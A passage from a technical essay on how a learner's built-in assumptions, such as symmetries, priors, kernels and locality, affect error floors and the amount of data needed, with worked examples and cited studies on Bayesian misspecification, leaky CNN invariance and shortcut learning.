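Only some mismatches produce an error floor. Wang and colleagues classify a symmetry separately for each input x and transformation T. It is correct if Tx also occurs in the data and the target treats it as the symmetry requires, incorrect if Tx occurs but the target treats it differently, and extrinsic if Tx never occurs. One task can contain all three. When digits are turned upside down, the symmetry is correct for 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

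| Target | Inputs | Evenness is | Floor of an even model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | −1 to 1 | Correct | 0 |
| x² + 0.3x | −1 to 1 | Incorrect | 0.03 |
| x² + 0.3x | 0 to 1 | Extrinsic | 0 |

In the last row, the even function x² + 0.3|x| agrees with the target on every input that occurs. Its values on negative inputs don't matter because none occur.

An extrinsic symmetry can still do harm. Wang and colleagues had a simulated robot push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, using a network equivariant to mirror reflection. The two sides of the workspace differed only in their shades of grey, so the network had to learn which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time, against 99.5 per cent for an ordinary network. A flexible enough equivariant network could represent the right behaviour, so more data or better training might reduce this shortfall.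 When the class of functions is small, however, an extrinsic symmetry can cause errors that no amount of data will remove. Wang and colleagues give an example of four points in space that a plane separates by height, where a linear rule that must ignore the sign of the height can classify at most three correctly.

A symmetry that does not strictly hold can also help. In the other versions of the duck task, where the researchers altered the images in ways that made the symmetry extrinsic, the symmetric network did better than the unconstrained one, especially with few examples. So before removing such a symmetry, one has to check whether the transformed inputs occur and whether their labels conflict.

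Sometimes a model assumes the right symmetry but the wrong effect on the output. If the target were just 0.3x, an even model would miss all of it, but a model whose output changes sign with its input could fit it exactly. Chen makes the same point about physical quantities that reverse when every spin in a system flips.

### Testing a symmetry on real data

The simplest way to test an assumed symmetry is to apply it to some training examples and ask a person to label the results. People will label an upside-down 6 as a 9, so the assumption that rotation preserves labels is wrong if 9s occur in the data.

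When the outputs are numbers, one can collect labels for pairs x and Tx and compute Chen's lower limit, which is a quarter of the average squared difference between the paired labels. Label noise inflates this average, so if each label has independent noise of variance σ², one should subtract 2σ² before dividing by four. For squared error, the floor depends only on the average label at each input. Chen notes that the noise may be asymmetric while the target is still symmetric, so a difference in the spread of the labels at x and Tx proves nothing about the floor.

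A third test needs no new labels for transformed inputs. One trains a flexible model without the symmetry, then averages its predictions over each orbit. *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* (2026) measures how much this changes the predictions by dividing the size of the difference between the model and its average by the size of the average. This takes one extra prediction per rotation and no retraining. A large value is ambiguous, since the model may have learned a real asymmetry in the target or may have learned badly. Held-out labels can separate the two cases. The asymmetry was mostly estimation error if averaging lowers the test error, and useful if averaging raises it.

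*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) reports a trial of this kind, with twenty trained models and nine candidate symmetries each. Symmetries that were too small were safe but gave only part of the benefit, and symmetries that were too large lowered the accuracy of the labels. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, did not reveal when a symmetry was too large. A model that spreads its confidence evenly over an orbit of k possibilities is right one time in k, which matches its confidence, even if the orbit is too big. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a wrong symmetry can also worsen calibration. Poor calibration is therefore a warning, though a well-calibrated model may still have the wrong symmetry.

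### What a Bayesian learner converges to

A Bayesian model is misspecified when none of its settings matches the process that produced the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts this with a poor prior, whose influence decreases as data accumulate. More data generally cannot undo the effect of a misspecified model. Although the coin learner's fault is in its prior, it counts as misspecification because a prior of zero is a hard assumption.

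The posterior still converges, but to the wrong place. Jewson credits Berk (1966) and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), among others, with showing that it concentrates on the member of the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true process. If p is the true process and q a candidate, the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = average of log(p(y)/q(y)), over data y drawn from p

It measures how much less probable q makes typical data than p does, per observation. For a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) = 0.082 for a candidate value of 0.5, and 0.184 for 0.6. Over 100 typical flips, the difference of 0.102 per flip multiplies up to odds of about 26,000 to 1 for 0.5 over 0.6, whatever moderate preference the prior had between them. The learner never compares either value with 0.3. For a straight line with normally distributed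 noise of fixed size, the closest member is the least-squares line, so a Bayesian who fits lines to x² ends at y = 1/3 like everyone else. (These results need certain regularity conditions, and without them a Bayesian learner can miss even the best member of its class.)

The closest member may not be useful. Suppose 95 per cent of measurements come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and 5 per cent from one centred on 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. The closest single normal distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.4, and describes neither group. The small group has this much influence because the divergence heavily penalises a model for giving observed data a very low probability. Jewson reviews other measures of distance that give such outliers less weight and so select a different member.

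Misspecification also makes the learner's uncertainty estimates unreliable. When the model is right and the sample is large, a 95 per cent posterior interval contains the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated samples. If the model is wrong, the interval no longer has this coverage, even for the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth. A common remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which widens the posterior. This can reduce overconfidence, but the target is still outside the learner's class.

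### When the class grows with the data

The error floor is permanent only if the class of functions the learner chooses from stays fixed. Many learners choose from a richer class when they have more examples, as decision trees do when they grow more leaves. *Consistent Regression using Data-Dependent Coverings* (2019) analyses learners of this kind that divide the inputs into cells and predict a constant in each. It splits the error into estimation error and floor in the same way, but uses a separate class for each sample size n, so the floor depends on n.

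In the x² problem, the best constant with one cell is 1/3, and the floor is 0.089, the same as for a line. The floor falls to 0.0044 with 10 equal cells and 0.00004 with 100. More cells leave fewer examples in each, which raises the estimation error, so the number of cells has to grow more slowly than the number of examples. If it grows as the cube root of n, 1,000 examples give 10 cells and a million give 100, and both the floor and the estimation error shrink.

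One way to predict whether more data will lower an error floor is to list the learner's restrictions and work out what each would be with ten times the data. In C4.5's trees, for example, a minimum number of examples per leaf becomes less restrictive as the data grows, but a fixed limit on tree size does not. A requirement that the output be even does not depend on size. A more direct test is to fit several class sizes to the largest sample available and compare their held-out errors. If the error keeps falling as the class grows, the size limit caused some of the apparent floor. If it doesn't fall, the restriction may be one that a larger class cannot loosen, although the larger classes may also just need more examples.

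### Constraints that leak

A calculated floor is also valid only if the learner satisfies its constraint, and popular designs often do not. Engineers usually assume that a convolutional network cannot detect position if it ends by taking the largest response anywhere in the image. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) placed the same image patch in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, and such a network with a single filter learned to identify the corner with perfect accuracy.

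Information about position leaks in at the image border. A convolution slides a small filter over the image, and where the filter hangs over the edge, the usual design fills the gap with zeros. A filter can learn to respond two pixels above and to the left of the patch it detects. If the patch is in the top-left corner, that response would land outside the image and the network discards it, but in the bottom-right corner the response stays inside. The largest response therefore differs between the two corners, although the network never records where it occurred. In deeper networks the effect reaches far from the border. ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, could still tell the corners apart with a border of 128 pixels around the image. No point in a standard 224-pixel photograph is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the effect could reach the whole photograph.

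Networks use this leak even when the task doesn't require them to learn position. Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks to say whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one. In the training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. They then tested the networks on images with the same positions and with the positions swapped.

| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same positions (%) | Accuracy, swapped positions (%) |
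|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zeros, the usual design | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Image wraps round to the other side | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Enough zeros for every filter weight to meet every pixel | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The last two designs close the leak, and their scores are identical on both tests.

Networks designed to ignore rotation can also fail to do so. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) studied networks that should be unable to distinguish an image from the same image after a quarter turn. Many such networks shrink the image by moving their filter several pixels at a time. If the steps do not fit the image exactly, the filter misses a strip along one side, and after rotation it misses a different strip. For an image i pixels wide, a filter k pixels wide and a step of s pixels, the symmetry is exact only if (i − k) is divisible by s in every layer.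 With a filter 3 pixels wide and a step of 2, one network learned to distinguish an image from its rotated copy when the images were 32 pixels wide, but could not when they were 33.

Edixhoven and colleagues also found that networks learn to widen the gap without being explicitly trained to. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a leaky network scored 94.8 per cent on upright pictures and an exact one scored 93.4. When the researchers rotated the test pictures by quarter turns, the exact network stayed at 93.4 per cent, but the leaky one fell to 79.2 because it had learned that photographs are usually upright.

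Both groups of researchers offer tests that others can copy. One is to train the network to tell an input from its transformed version, which an exact constraint makes impossible. Another is to give the network both versions, before and after training, and measure how far its outputs differ from what the symmetry requires. A third is to build a test set in which the feature the network should ignore suggests the wrong answer.

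If the constraint is not fully enforced, the learner can learn from data to get around it, so it behaves more like a soft assumption than a hard one. Whether to enforce it fully depends on whether the symmetry is true. Kayhan and van Gemert say that a network should use position where position distinguishes the classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, full enforcement raised accuracy from 26.4 to 31.1 per cent with 50 images per class, but made little difference with the full training set.

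## Estimating how much data overrides a mere preference

When an assumption ranks the target low but doesn't rule it out, a learner will usually find it with enough data. This may take a few hundred extra examples or more than anyone could collect, depending on the form and strength of the preference.

### A prior that washes out

The coin learner of the previous section allowed only probabilities of 0.5 or more, so it never found the true value of 0.3. Suppose another learner allows every probability but strongly expects heads. Its prior is Beta(90, 10), a curve that peaks near 0.9 and has the same effect as having already seen 90 heads and 10 tails. After n real flips with k heads, the mean of its posterior is (90 + k)/(100 + n). On average k is 0.3n, so the estimate is too high by

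(90 + 0.3n)/(100 + n) − 0.3 = 60/(100 + n)

Suppose a learner's prior about a coin is equivalent to 100 imaginary flips and is centred 0.6 away from the true chance of heads. After 100 real flips the expected error is 0.30, and the learner still puts the chance of heads at about 0.6. The expected error falls to 0.05 after 1,100 flips and 0.01 after 5,900. In general, if a prior is equivalent to N imaginary observations and is centred a distance g from the truth, the learner needs N(g/ε − 1) real observations to bring the expected error down to ε.

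A learner with a flat prior, which treats every probability as equally likely, is too high on average by only 0.4/(2 + n). Nearly all of its error comes from chance variation in the flips. The table compares the two learners by their typical error (the root-mean-square distance from 0.3), which includes this variation.

| Flips | Typical error, Beta(90, 10) prior | Typical error, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
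| 100 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 1,100 | 0.052 | 0.014 |
| 5,900 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00046 | 0.00046 |

To reach a typical error of 0.05, the learner that expects heads needs about 1,140 flips and the one with a flat prior needs about 80. For an error of 0.01 they need about 7,000 and 2,100, and for 0.001 they need 226,000 and 210,000. Statisticians say that the prior washes out, because the error it causes shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the error due to luck shrinks only as 1/√n, so luck eventually accounts for almost all of the error.

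### The price of an unlikely rule

Many learners choose among separate rules instead of estimating one number. One can then express the preference in bits. A rule h with prior probability P(h) costs log₂(1/P(h)) bits, so a rule with a prior of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits. Wilson uses a guarantee, often called the Occam bound, that turns this cost into a number of examples. For a learner that can list its possible rules, with prior probabilities fixed before it sees the data, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every rule at once:

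true error of h ≤ training error of h + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that n independent examples understate a fixed rule's error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives the square root above. The chance that at least one rule exceeds its margin is then at most the sum of P(h)δ over all rules, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every margin holds, including the margin for whichever rule the learner picks after seeing the data. A rule with a smaller P(h) gets a smaller share of δ, so it needs a wider margin.

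With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.022 for a 10-bit rule and 0.060 for a 100-bit rule. If both get 3 per cent of the training examples wrong, the upper bound on true error is 5.2 per cent for the first and 9.0 per cent for the second. The 100-bit rule would need about 73,000 examples to reach a margin of 0.022, which is about seven times as many, although its prior probability is lower by a factor of 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷.

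The bound also suggests when a learner will switch to a disfavoured target. Suppose the learner picks the rule with the lowest right-hand side, and noise has made 10 per cent of the labels wrong. The target has a 100-bit code, and a rival with a 10-bit code disagrees with it on a tenth of all inputs. The target then disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels and the rival with 18 per cent. The difference between their margins is 5.35/√(2n), which falls below the 8-point difference in error at about 2,240 examples. After that, the learner tends to pick the target. If the rival were only one point worse than the target, the switch would take about 143,000 examples, but until then the learner's error would be only one point higher than the target's.

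A Bayesian learner that knows the noise rate would switch sooner. When the two rules disagree about an example, its label multiplies the odds by nine in favour of one rule, which is the target nine times out of ten. The target therefore gains an average of 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits, per disagreement. The rules disagree on one example in ten, so the average gain is about 0.25 bits per example, which is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the rules. At that rate, the target makes up its 90-bit handicap after about 355 examples. The Occam bound requires more examples because it has to hold whatever process produced the data.

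For a neural network, nobody can write down P(h) directly. Wilson compresses the trained network and uses the size of the compressed file, with a small correction, as the network's description length in bits. A one-megabyte file is 8 million bits, so bringing the margin down to 5 percentage points would take about 1.1 billion examples. A wide margin does not show that the network's error is high, since the bound is only an upper limit. The bound also holds when its prior differs from the learner's own, though a large difference may make it too loose to be useful.

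A well-chosen soft preference can do very little harm. Using data from targets of varying complexity, Wilson fitted a quadratic, a 15th-degree polynomial, and a 15th-degree polynomial with the increasing penalty on higher powers described earlier. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better at every training-set size. On small samples it competed with the quadratic, and on large ones it could use the higher powers that the quadratic lacks.

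### When a Bayesian learner is sure to recover

The mathematician J. L. Doob showed in 1949 that, under weak conditions, a Bayesian learner converges to the truth except for a set of possible truths to which its own prior gives probability zero. This reassures only someone who already trusts the prior, because the actual truth may be in that set. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gave a condition that one can check for a particular truth p₀. The prior has to give positive probability to the candidates within every distance ε of the truth, however small ε is:

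Π({p : KL(p₀‖p) ≤ ε}) > 0 for every ε > 0

where Π is the prior and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence defined in the previous section. Schwartz's theorem also requires that some statistical test can reliably separate the truth from all the candidates outside any given neighbourhood of it, once there are enough data. If both conditions hold, the posterior concentrates on the truth. It follows that two such learners with different priors end up agreeing, which *Schwartz's Theorem and weak posterior consistency* (2021) describes as "merging opinions".

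The positive probability can be extremely small. The Beta(90, 10) prior assigns a probability of less than 10⁻³⁰ to the heads probability being between 0.25 and 0.35, but with enough data the learner still finds the true value of 0.3.

It matters that the condition measures closeness by divergence. In an example of Schwartz's, each candidate distribution has a label θ between 0 and 1/2. The data come from θ = 0, which spreads observations evenly between 0 and 1. A candidate with a small positive θ spreads them almost evenly too, but gives values below θ a density of e^(−1/(θ+θ²)). For θ = 0.01, about one observation in a hundred falls below 0.01, and each cuts the candidate's odds by a factor of about e⁹⁹. The average loss is therefore about one natural-log unit per observation, and it is much the same for every small positive θ. None of these candidates is close to the truth in divergence,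 even though their distributions look nearly identical to it.

Whether the learner succeeds then depends on the prior. A prior spread evenly over θ still leads the learner to the truth, because it puts enough probability on values of θ so close to 0 that no observation has yet fallen below them. Schwartz's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The learner fails if the prior thins out exponentially fast near 0, even though such a prior also gives positive probability to every interval starting at 0.

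Schwartz's condition does not determine how quickly a learner converges on the right rule. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) imagine a very large network for classifying photographs in which every unit connects to every input. Such a network can represent almost any rule, including the right one, but its prior is spread so evenly that the posterior does not narrow efficiently. To find out how slowly such a learner converges, we need a method whose errors we can calculate in advance.

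### Kernel regression and its modes

Kernel regression is such a method. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two inputs are, and the learner predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs. Under certain conditions, training an extremely wide neural network is equivalent to kernel regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel, so the results below also apply to those networks.

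A kernel and a distribution of inputs determine a list of basic functions, called modes, that can be added together to build other functions. Each mode has a positive number η, its eigenvalue, and including an amount a of the mode in the learned function adds a penalty of a²/η. The learner therefore readily uses modes with large eigenvalues, but uses modes with small ones only when it has many examples that require them.

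Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the learning curve, the average test error after n examples. Let aᵢ be the amount of mode i in the target, σ² the variance of the label noise and λ the strength of the penalty. If every mode has a positive eigenvalue, the squared error is

E(n) = [Σ aᵢ² (κ/(κ + nηᵢ))² + σ²γ] / (1 − γ)

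with

κ = λ + Σ κηᵢ/(κ + nηᵢ)

γ = Σ nηᵢ²/(κ + nηᵢ)²

The fraction κ/(κ + nηᵢ) is the average share of mode i that the learned function still lacks. The learner has recovered half of a mode when nηᵢ = κ, so it needs fewer examples to learn modes with larger eigenvalues. The value of κ depends on all the eigenvalues because the same examples have to determine every mode. The formula describes the average over many training sets in the limit of large n, and it was derived with methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. It still closely matched Canatar and colleagues' experiments, sometimes with only a few examples.

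The simplest case has N modes with equal eigenvalues of 1/N, no noise and no added penalty. For n below N, the equations give κ = 1 − n/N and γ = n/N. The error, as a share of its starting value, is then (1 − n/N)²/(1 − n/N) = 1 − n/N. It falls in a straight line and reaches zero when n = N, so learning N equally ranked modes takes N examples. (Noisy labels can make the error rise for a while around that point.)

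With many unequal modes, a rougher approximation often applies. When the eigenvalues fall off as a power of their rank, the labels contain no noise and there is no added penalty, the error after n examples is roughly the part of the target that lies beyond the first n modes. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) bases its calculations on this approximation. A low rank increases the data needed much more here than under the Occam bound. Specifying the millionth rule on a list of equally likely rules takes about 20 bits, but learning the millionth mode takes about a million examples, because kernel regression cannot pick out one mode and ignore those ranked above it.

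### Task-model alignment

The amount of data needed therefore depends on where the target sits in the learner's ranking. Canatar and colleagues call this task-model alignment and measure it with C(k), the share of the target's power (the sum of the aᵢ²) that lies in the first k modes. If two targets have the same inputs and kernel, the one with the higher C(k) at every k has the lower error, relative to its total power, at every number of examples.

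In a test on handwritten digits with the kernel of a wide two-layer network, telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The two tasks had very similar eigenvalues, but C(k) rose faster for the 0s and 1s. Similarly, the Gaussian kernel, a common choice, had nearly the same eigenvalues on digits as on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but very different alignment with their labels. The difference in difficulty came mainly from how the labels lined up with the modes.

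Anyone with a labeled sample can make the same measurement by computing the similarity of every pair of inputs, finding the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, and checking how much of the labels the leading eigenvectors capture. If that share rises slowly as more eigenvectors are included, it is a sign that the kernel suits the task badly. However, a sample of n examples gives estimates of at most n modes, so the measurement provides little information about any part of the target that lies in later modes.

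### Kernels that treat all directions alike

Many popular kernels, including the Gaussian and the kernels of wide fully connected networks, are rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating all the inputs together leaves every similarity score unchanged. If the inputs are also spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, the modes fall into groups by degree. Linear functions have degree 1, products of two coordinates such as x₁x₂ have degree 2, and so on. All the modes of one degree share an eigenvalue, because rotations turn them into one another without changing the kernel.

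When D is large, there are about Dᵏ/k! modes of degree k. So, as in the case of N equal modes, learning the degree-k part of a target takes a number of examples proportional to Dᵏ. The counts for 100 inputs are as follows.

| Degree of the target | Modes of that degree, for 100 inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,049 |
| 3 | 171,600 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 |

In Canatar and colleagues' simulation with 100 inputs, the error fell in stages, first near 100 examples and then near 5,000. Until the learner has enough examples for a given degree, that part of the target acts like noise in the labels. A target as simple as x₁x₂ therefore requires thousands of examples, because the learner treats it as no more likely than thousands of other degree-2 functions.

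Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved a related result about irrelevant inputs. It applies to rotation-invariant learners, whose predictions never change when the training and test inputs are rotated together. These include support vector machines with most kernels, logistic regression (a linear method for yes/no labels) with a penalty on squared weights, and fully connected networks that start from suitably random weights. For any such learner with D inputs, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first input exceeds a threshold, but the learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to D/ε to reach an error of ε.

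When many inputs are irrelevant, logistic regression can need fewer examples if it penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. This penalty tends to set weights to exactly zero, and Ng proved that the number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. In his experiments with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the error with this penalty stayed very low with as many as 1,000 inputs. The error with the squared penalty rose quickly towards one half, which is no better than guessing.

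The Occam bound helps explain the logarithmic dependence on the number of inputs. Naming one relevant input among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a learner that prefers rules with few inputs needs few extra examples to find it. A rotation-invariant learner cannot favour the first input over a mixture of all 1,000, since a rotation turns one into the other. Decision trees with axis-parallel splits are not rotation-invariant, so the preference that made C4.5 less accurate on sloped boundaries helps here.

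Ng's lower bound concerns the worst case, and it multiplies the number of examples needed without necessarily changing how the error falls as data accumulate. If a learner needs D/ε examples to reach error ε and D is fixed, ten times the data still cuts the error tenfold.

### When the exponent changes

Learning curves often follow a power law over a wide range, with error proportional to n^(−β) for n training examples. Cutting the error tenfold then takes 10^(1/β) times as much data, which is ten times as much for β = 1 and ten billion times as much for β = 0.1. The extra data needed to overcome a preference that lowers β therefore grows as the target error shrinks.

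Suppose the cell-based learner of the previous section has d inputs and cells with sides of length h. If the target has a bounded slope, treating it as constant within a cell adds a squared error of about h². With n examples, each cell holds about nhᵈ of them, so label noise adds about 1/(nhᵈ). The best h makes the two errors roughly equal, which gives h ≈ n^(−1/(2+d)) and a total error of about n^(−2/(2+d)).

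This is a case of a classical result in statistics. If all one knows about the target is that it has s bounded derivatives, the best rate that any learner can promise for squared error is

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

If the target has one derivative (s = 1) and there are two inputs, squared error falls as n^(−1/2), so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times the data. With 20 inputs it falls as n^(−1/11), and the same cut takes 10¹¹ times the data. If 1,000 examples gave an error of 0.1, reaching 0.01 would take 10¹⁴ examples. Knowing that the target has 20 derivatives instead of one would improve the rate for 20 inputs to n^(−2/3), and a tenfold cut would then take only about 32 times the data.

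A learner that assumes too little can therefore do much worse than necessary. If the target is a quadratic function of 20 inputs, a learner that fits quadratics has 231 coefficients to estimate, and its squared error falls as 1/n, so ten times as much data cuts the error to a tenth. The learner that fits a constant in each cell will also reach this target eventually, but its error falls only as n^(−1/11) because it cannot take advantage of the target's smoothness.

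Favero and colleagues studied the same effect for locality, the assumption that nearby inputs, such as neighbouring pixels, matter together. Their targets are sums of random functions, each of which depends on t adjacent inputs out of d. The learner is a kernel modelled on a simple convolutional network with filters w inputs wide, so it also assumes a sum of local functions but may have the wrong width. When w is at least t, and the learner's own smoothness is not too low for the target's, they find that

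β = α/w

where α measures how smooth the target is. The total number of inputs d does not appear. If w is smaller than t, the learner cannot represent the target and the error stalls at a floor. The table shows what the formula implies for α = 1, the value in their main experiments, and an illustrative target with t = 3 and d = 9.

| Filter width w | β | Data needed for a tenfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|
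| 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 3 (matched) | 1/3 | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 1/5 | 100,000 times |
| 9 (all the inputs) | 1/9 | 1,000,000,000 times |

If the learner's filter is wide enough, its width sets the exponent, regardless of the target's filter width. Much as in Ng's problem, a kernel method cannot learn that only three of the five inputs in each patch matter, so the data it needs grows as if all five did.

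The convolutional network also assumes that the same function applies in every position. A learner tested without this assumption had the same exponent, but needed more examples by a factor equal to the number of patches, because it had to learn the function separately in each position. In this setting, a wrong assumption about position multiplies the number of examples needed, while one about distance changes the exponent.

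Part of the derivation is not rigorous, but the predicted exponents matched simulations at sample sizes as small as a few hundred. Favero and colleagues also proved a related result for a learner whose penalty shrinks as the data grow, and the exponent again depended on the filter width, not on d. On CIFAR-10, smaller filters also gave errors that fell faster. Since real images have small features inside larger ones, a single layer of fixed-width filters is a crude model of the networks people use. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) extends the analysis to infinitely wide deep convolutional networks and finds that they can adapt to the spatial scale of a local target.

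Practical networks learn from images far faster than the general rate suggests. Favero and colleagues cite exponents of about 0.3 to 0.5 for leading networks on ImageNet, where each picture has many thousands of pixel values. At those exponents, cutting error tenfold takes between 100 and about 2,000 times the data. Networks could not learn this fast if they relied only on similar images having similar labels, so their preferences must match much of the structure in photographs.

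### Convergence without a guaranteed rate

Some learners are universally consistent, meaning they are certain to reach the best possible predictions whatever the target. Charles Stone proved this in 1977 for several methods, including nearest neighbours, as *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994) recounts. The nearest-neighbour method predicts the average output of the k training examples closest to the new input. It is universally consistent if k grows without limit as the number of examples, n, grows, while k/n shrinks to zero, for instance by using 100 neighbours for 10,000 examples and 1,000 for a million. Spiegelman and Sacks (1980), in *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression*, proved the same for methods that average the outputs of the examples within a window around the new input.

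Universal consistency does not guarantee any rate of convergence, and Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that no classification learner can guarantee one for all distributions. For any learner, any lowest achievable error strictly between 0 and one half, and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a fixed distribution of inputs and labels on which the learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by more than the sequence's value at infinitely many sample sizes. The sequence could be 1/ln(ln n), which is still about 0.18 when n is 10¹⁰⁰.

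The two results are compatible because the target is chosen at a different point in each. Stone's theorem says that for any fixed target, some sample size is large enough. In Devroye's, the rate is fixed first, and there is then some target on which the learner converges more slowly than that rate.

The argument against learning without assumptions helps explain why. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and their probability is spread so thinly that after n examples a sizeable share of it still falls on numbers the learner has never seen. Some labelings of those numbers will make the learner wrong on about half of that share. Spreading the probability more thinly can make the unseen share shrink as slowly as one likes, though the learner's error still goes to zero because it eventually sees every number.

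For any fixed target, some number of examples is enough for a universally consistent learner. We can estimate that number, and judge whether anyone could collect that many, only by assuming something about the target, such as how smooth or local it is, or how well it lines up with the learner's modes.

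## Checking that the data and the training method can reveal the right rule

Estimates of how much data will override a learner's preference assume that the examples distinguish the right rule from other rules and that the learner makes full use of them. If either assumption fails, the learner can stay wrong no matter how much data it gets, even when its hypothesis class contains the right rule.

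### Rules that agree on the training data

If two rules give the same output for every input that the training source produces, the data change a Bayesian learner's probability for both by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same however many examples there are.

The rules x² + 0.3x and x² + 0.3|x| give the same outputs for all inputs between 0 and 1. A learner that slightly prefers even functions will choose the second, and more data from that range won't change its choice. A single noise-free example at x = −1 would distinguish the rules, because the first gives 0.7 there and the second gives 1.3.

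More often the rival rules disagree on a small fraction of inputs. Suppose the prior favours the wrong rule by 100 bits, a fraction p of the examples distinguishes the two rules, and each of those adds an average of b bits of evidence for the right rule. The learner then needs about 100/(pb) examples. With one bit per distinguishing example and one such example in 1,000, it needs about 100,000 examples, of which only about 100 affect the odds. An average of one bit corresponds to labels that are wrong about 22 per cent of the time, and cleaner labels would give more evidence per example. If only one example in a million distinguishes the rules, the learner needs about 100 million.

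Someone who can choose the inputs needs only about 100 examples, all from the region where the rules disagree. Finding that region requires some idea of what the rival rule is. One way to look for a rival rule is to train several learners with different designs or starting weights and collect labels where their predictions differ. Agreement between the learners is weaker evidence, since they may all share the same wrong preference.

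### Shortcuts

Often a feature happens to correlate with the label in the training data, such as the background of a photograph. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the problem by splitting each input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides, but it adds none once the system is in use. A predictor that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut.

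Suppose the background matches the label in 99 per cent of the training images. A rule that uses only the background will be right on 99 per cent of the training images and of held-out images from the same source. If there are two equally common classes and the background stops being informative, the rule's accuracy drops to 50 per cent. A standard held-out test therefore cannot reveal the shortcut. Finding it requires measuring accuracy separately on the examples where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

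*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports accuracy by group for networks trained on several datasets of this kind. All the networks scored well overall on both training and validation data. Many also got every training example right in the minority groups, where the shortcut fails. But on unseen data, accuracy on the worst group was below 10 per cent in several cases. In a task with two classes, random guessing would be right about half the time, so these networks were using the shortcut even where it gave the wrong answer.

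The perfect scores on the minority training examples suggest that the networks had memorised them. The estimate of 100,000 examples assumes that each distinguishing example is evidence for the right rule, but a flexible network can fit such an example without learning anything general from it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once a classifier uses the shortcut to fit the majority confidently, the error on those examples flattens out and does little to push the classifier towards the core feature. The classifier then overfits the remaining minority examples. Rebalancing the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label can prevent this, but it often requires knowing what the shortcut is.

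### Directions that the training data never covered

Some training sets contain no examples that distinguish the right rule from wrong ones. In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) trained networks to predict simulated motion whose physics was the same in every direction. The training data covered only a 50-degree wedge of the circle, and the tests covered the whole circle. One network had the rotation symmetry built in. The others did not, and ranged from 3,800 to 337,000 parameters.

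The symmetric network's error was almost the same inside and outside the wedge. Inside the wedge, the largest unconstrained network's error was 31 to 166 times lower than the smallest's, depending on the random seed. The largest had 56 times as many parameters as the symmetric network and a lower error inside the wedge, but outside it, its error was still 10 to 155 times the symmetric network's.

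The experiment tested only network size, since all the networks had the same data, but Wang also gives an argument that covers extra data from the same wedge. Suppose we know only that the target's slope is at most L, and the training input nearest to a new point is a distance D away. Two targets can then fit every training example and still differ by up to 2LD at the new point, so any learner risks an error of at least LD there. With L = 2 and D = 0.5, this error is 1. Neither the size of the network nor the number of examples inside the wedge affects this limit.

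Data from outside the wedge helps. In a related task where a simulated agent pushes a block, an unconstrained network's error was 1.8 to 2.8 times as large outside its training range as inside. When Wang added rotated copies of the training examples, the ratio fell to between 0.93 and 1.02. The copies are correct only if the physics is the same in every direction, so they introduce the symmetry assumption through the data instead of the network's design.

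Wang also gradually broke the symmetry by stretching the simulated physics along one axis. When the symmetry was exact, the symmetric network did 68 to 320 times better outside the wedge than the unconstrained one. Its error grew smoothly with the stretching, and past a fairly small amount it did worse than the unconstrained network.

### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

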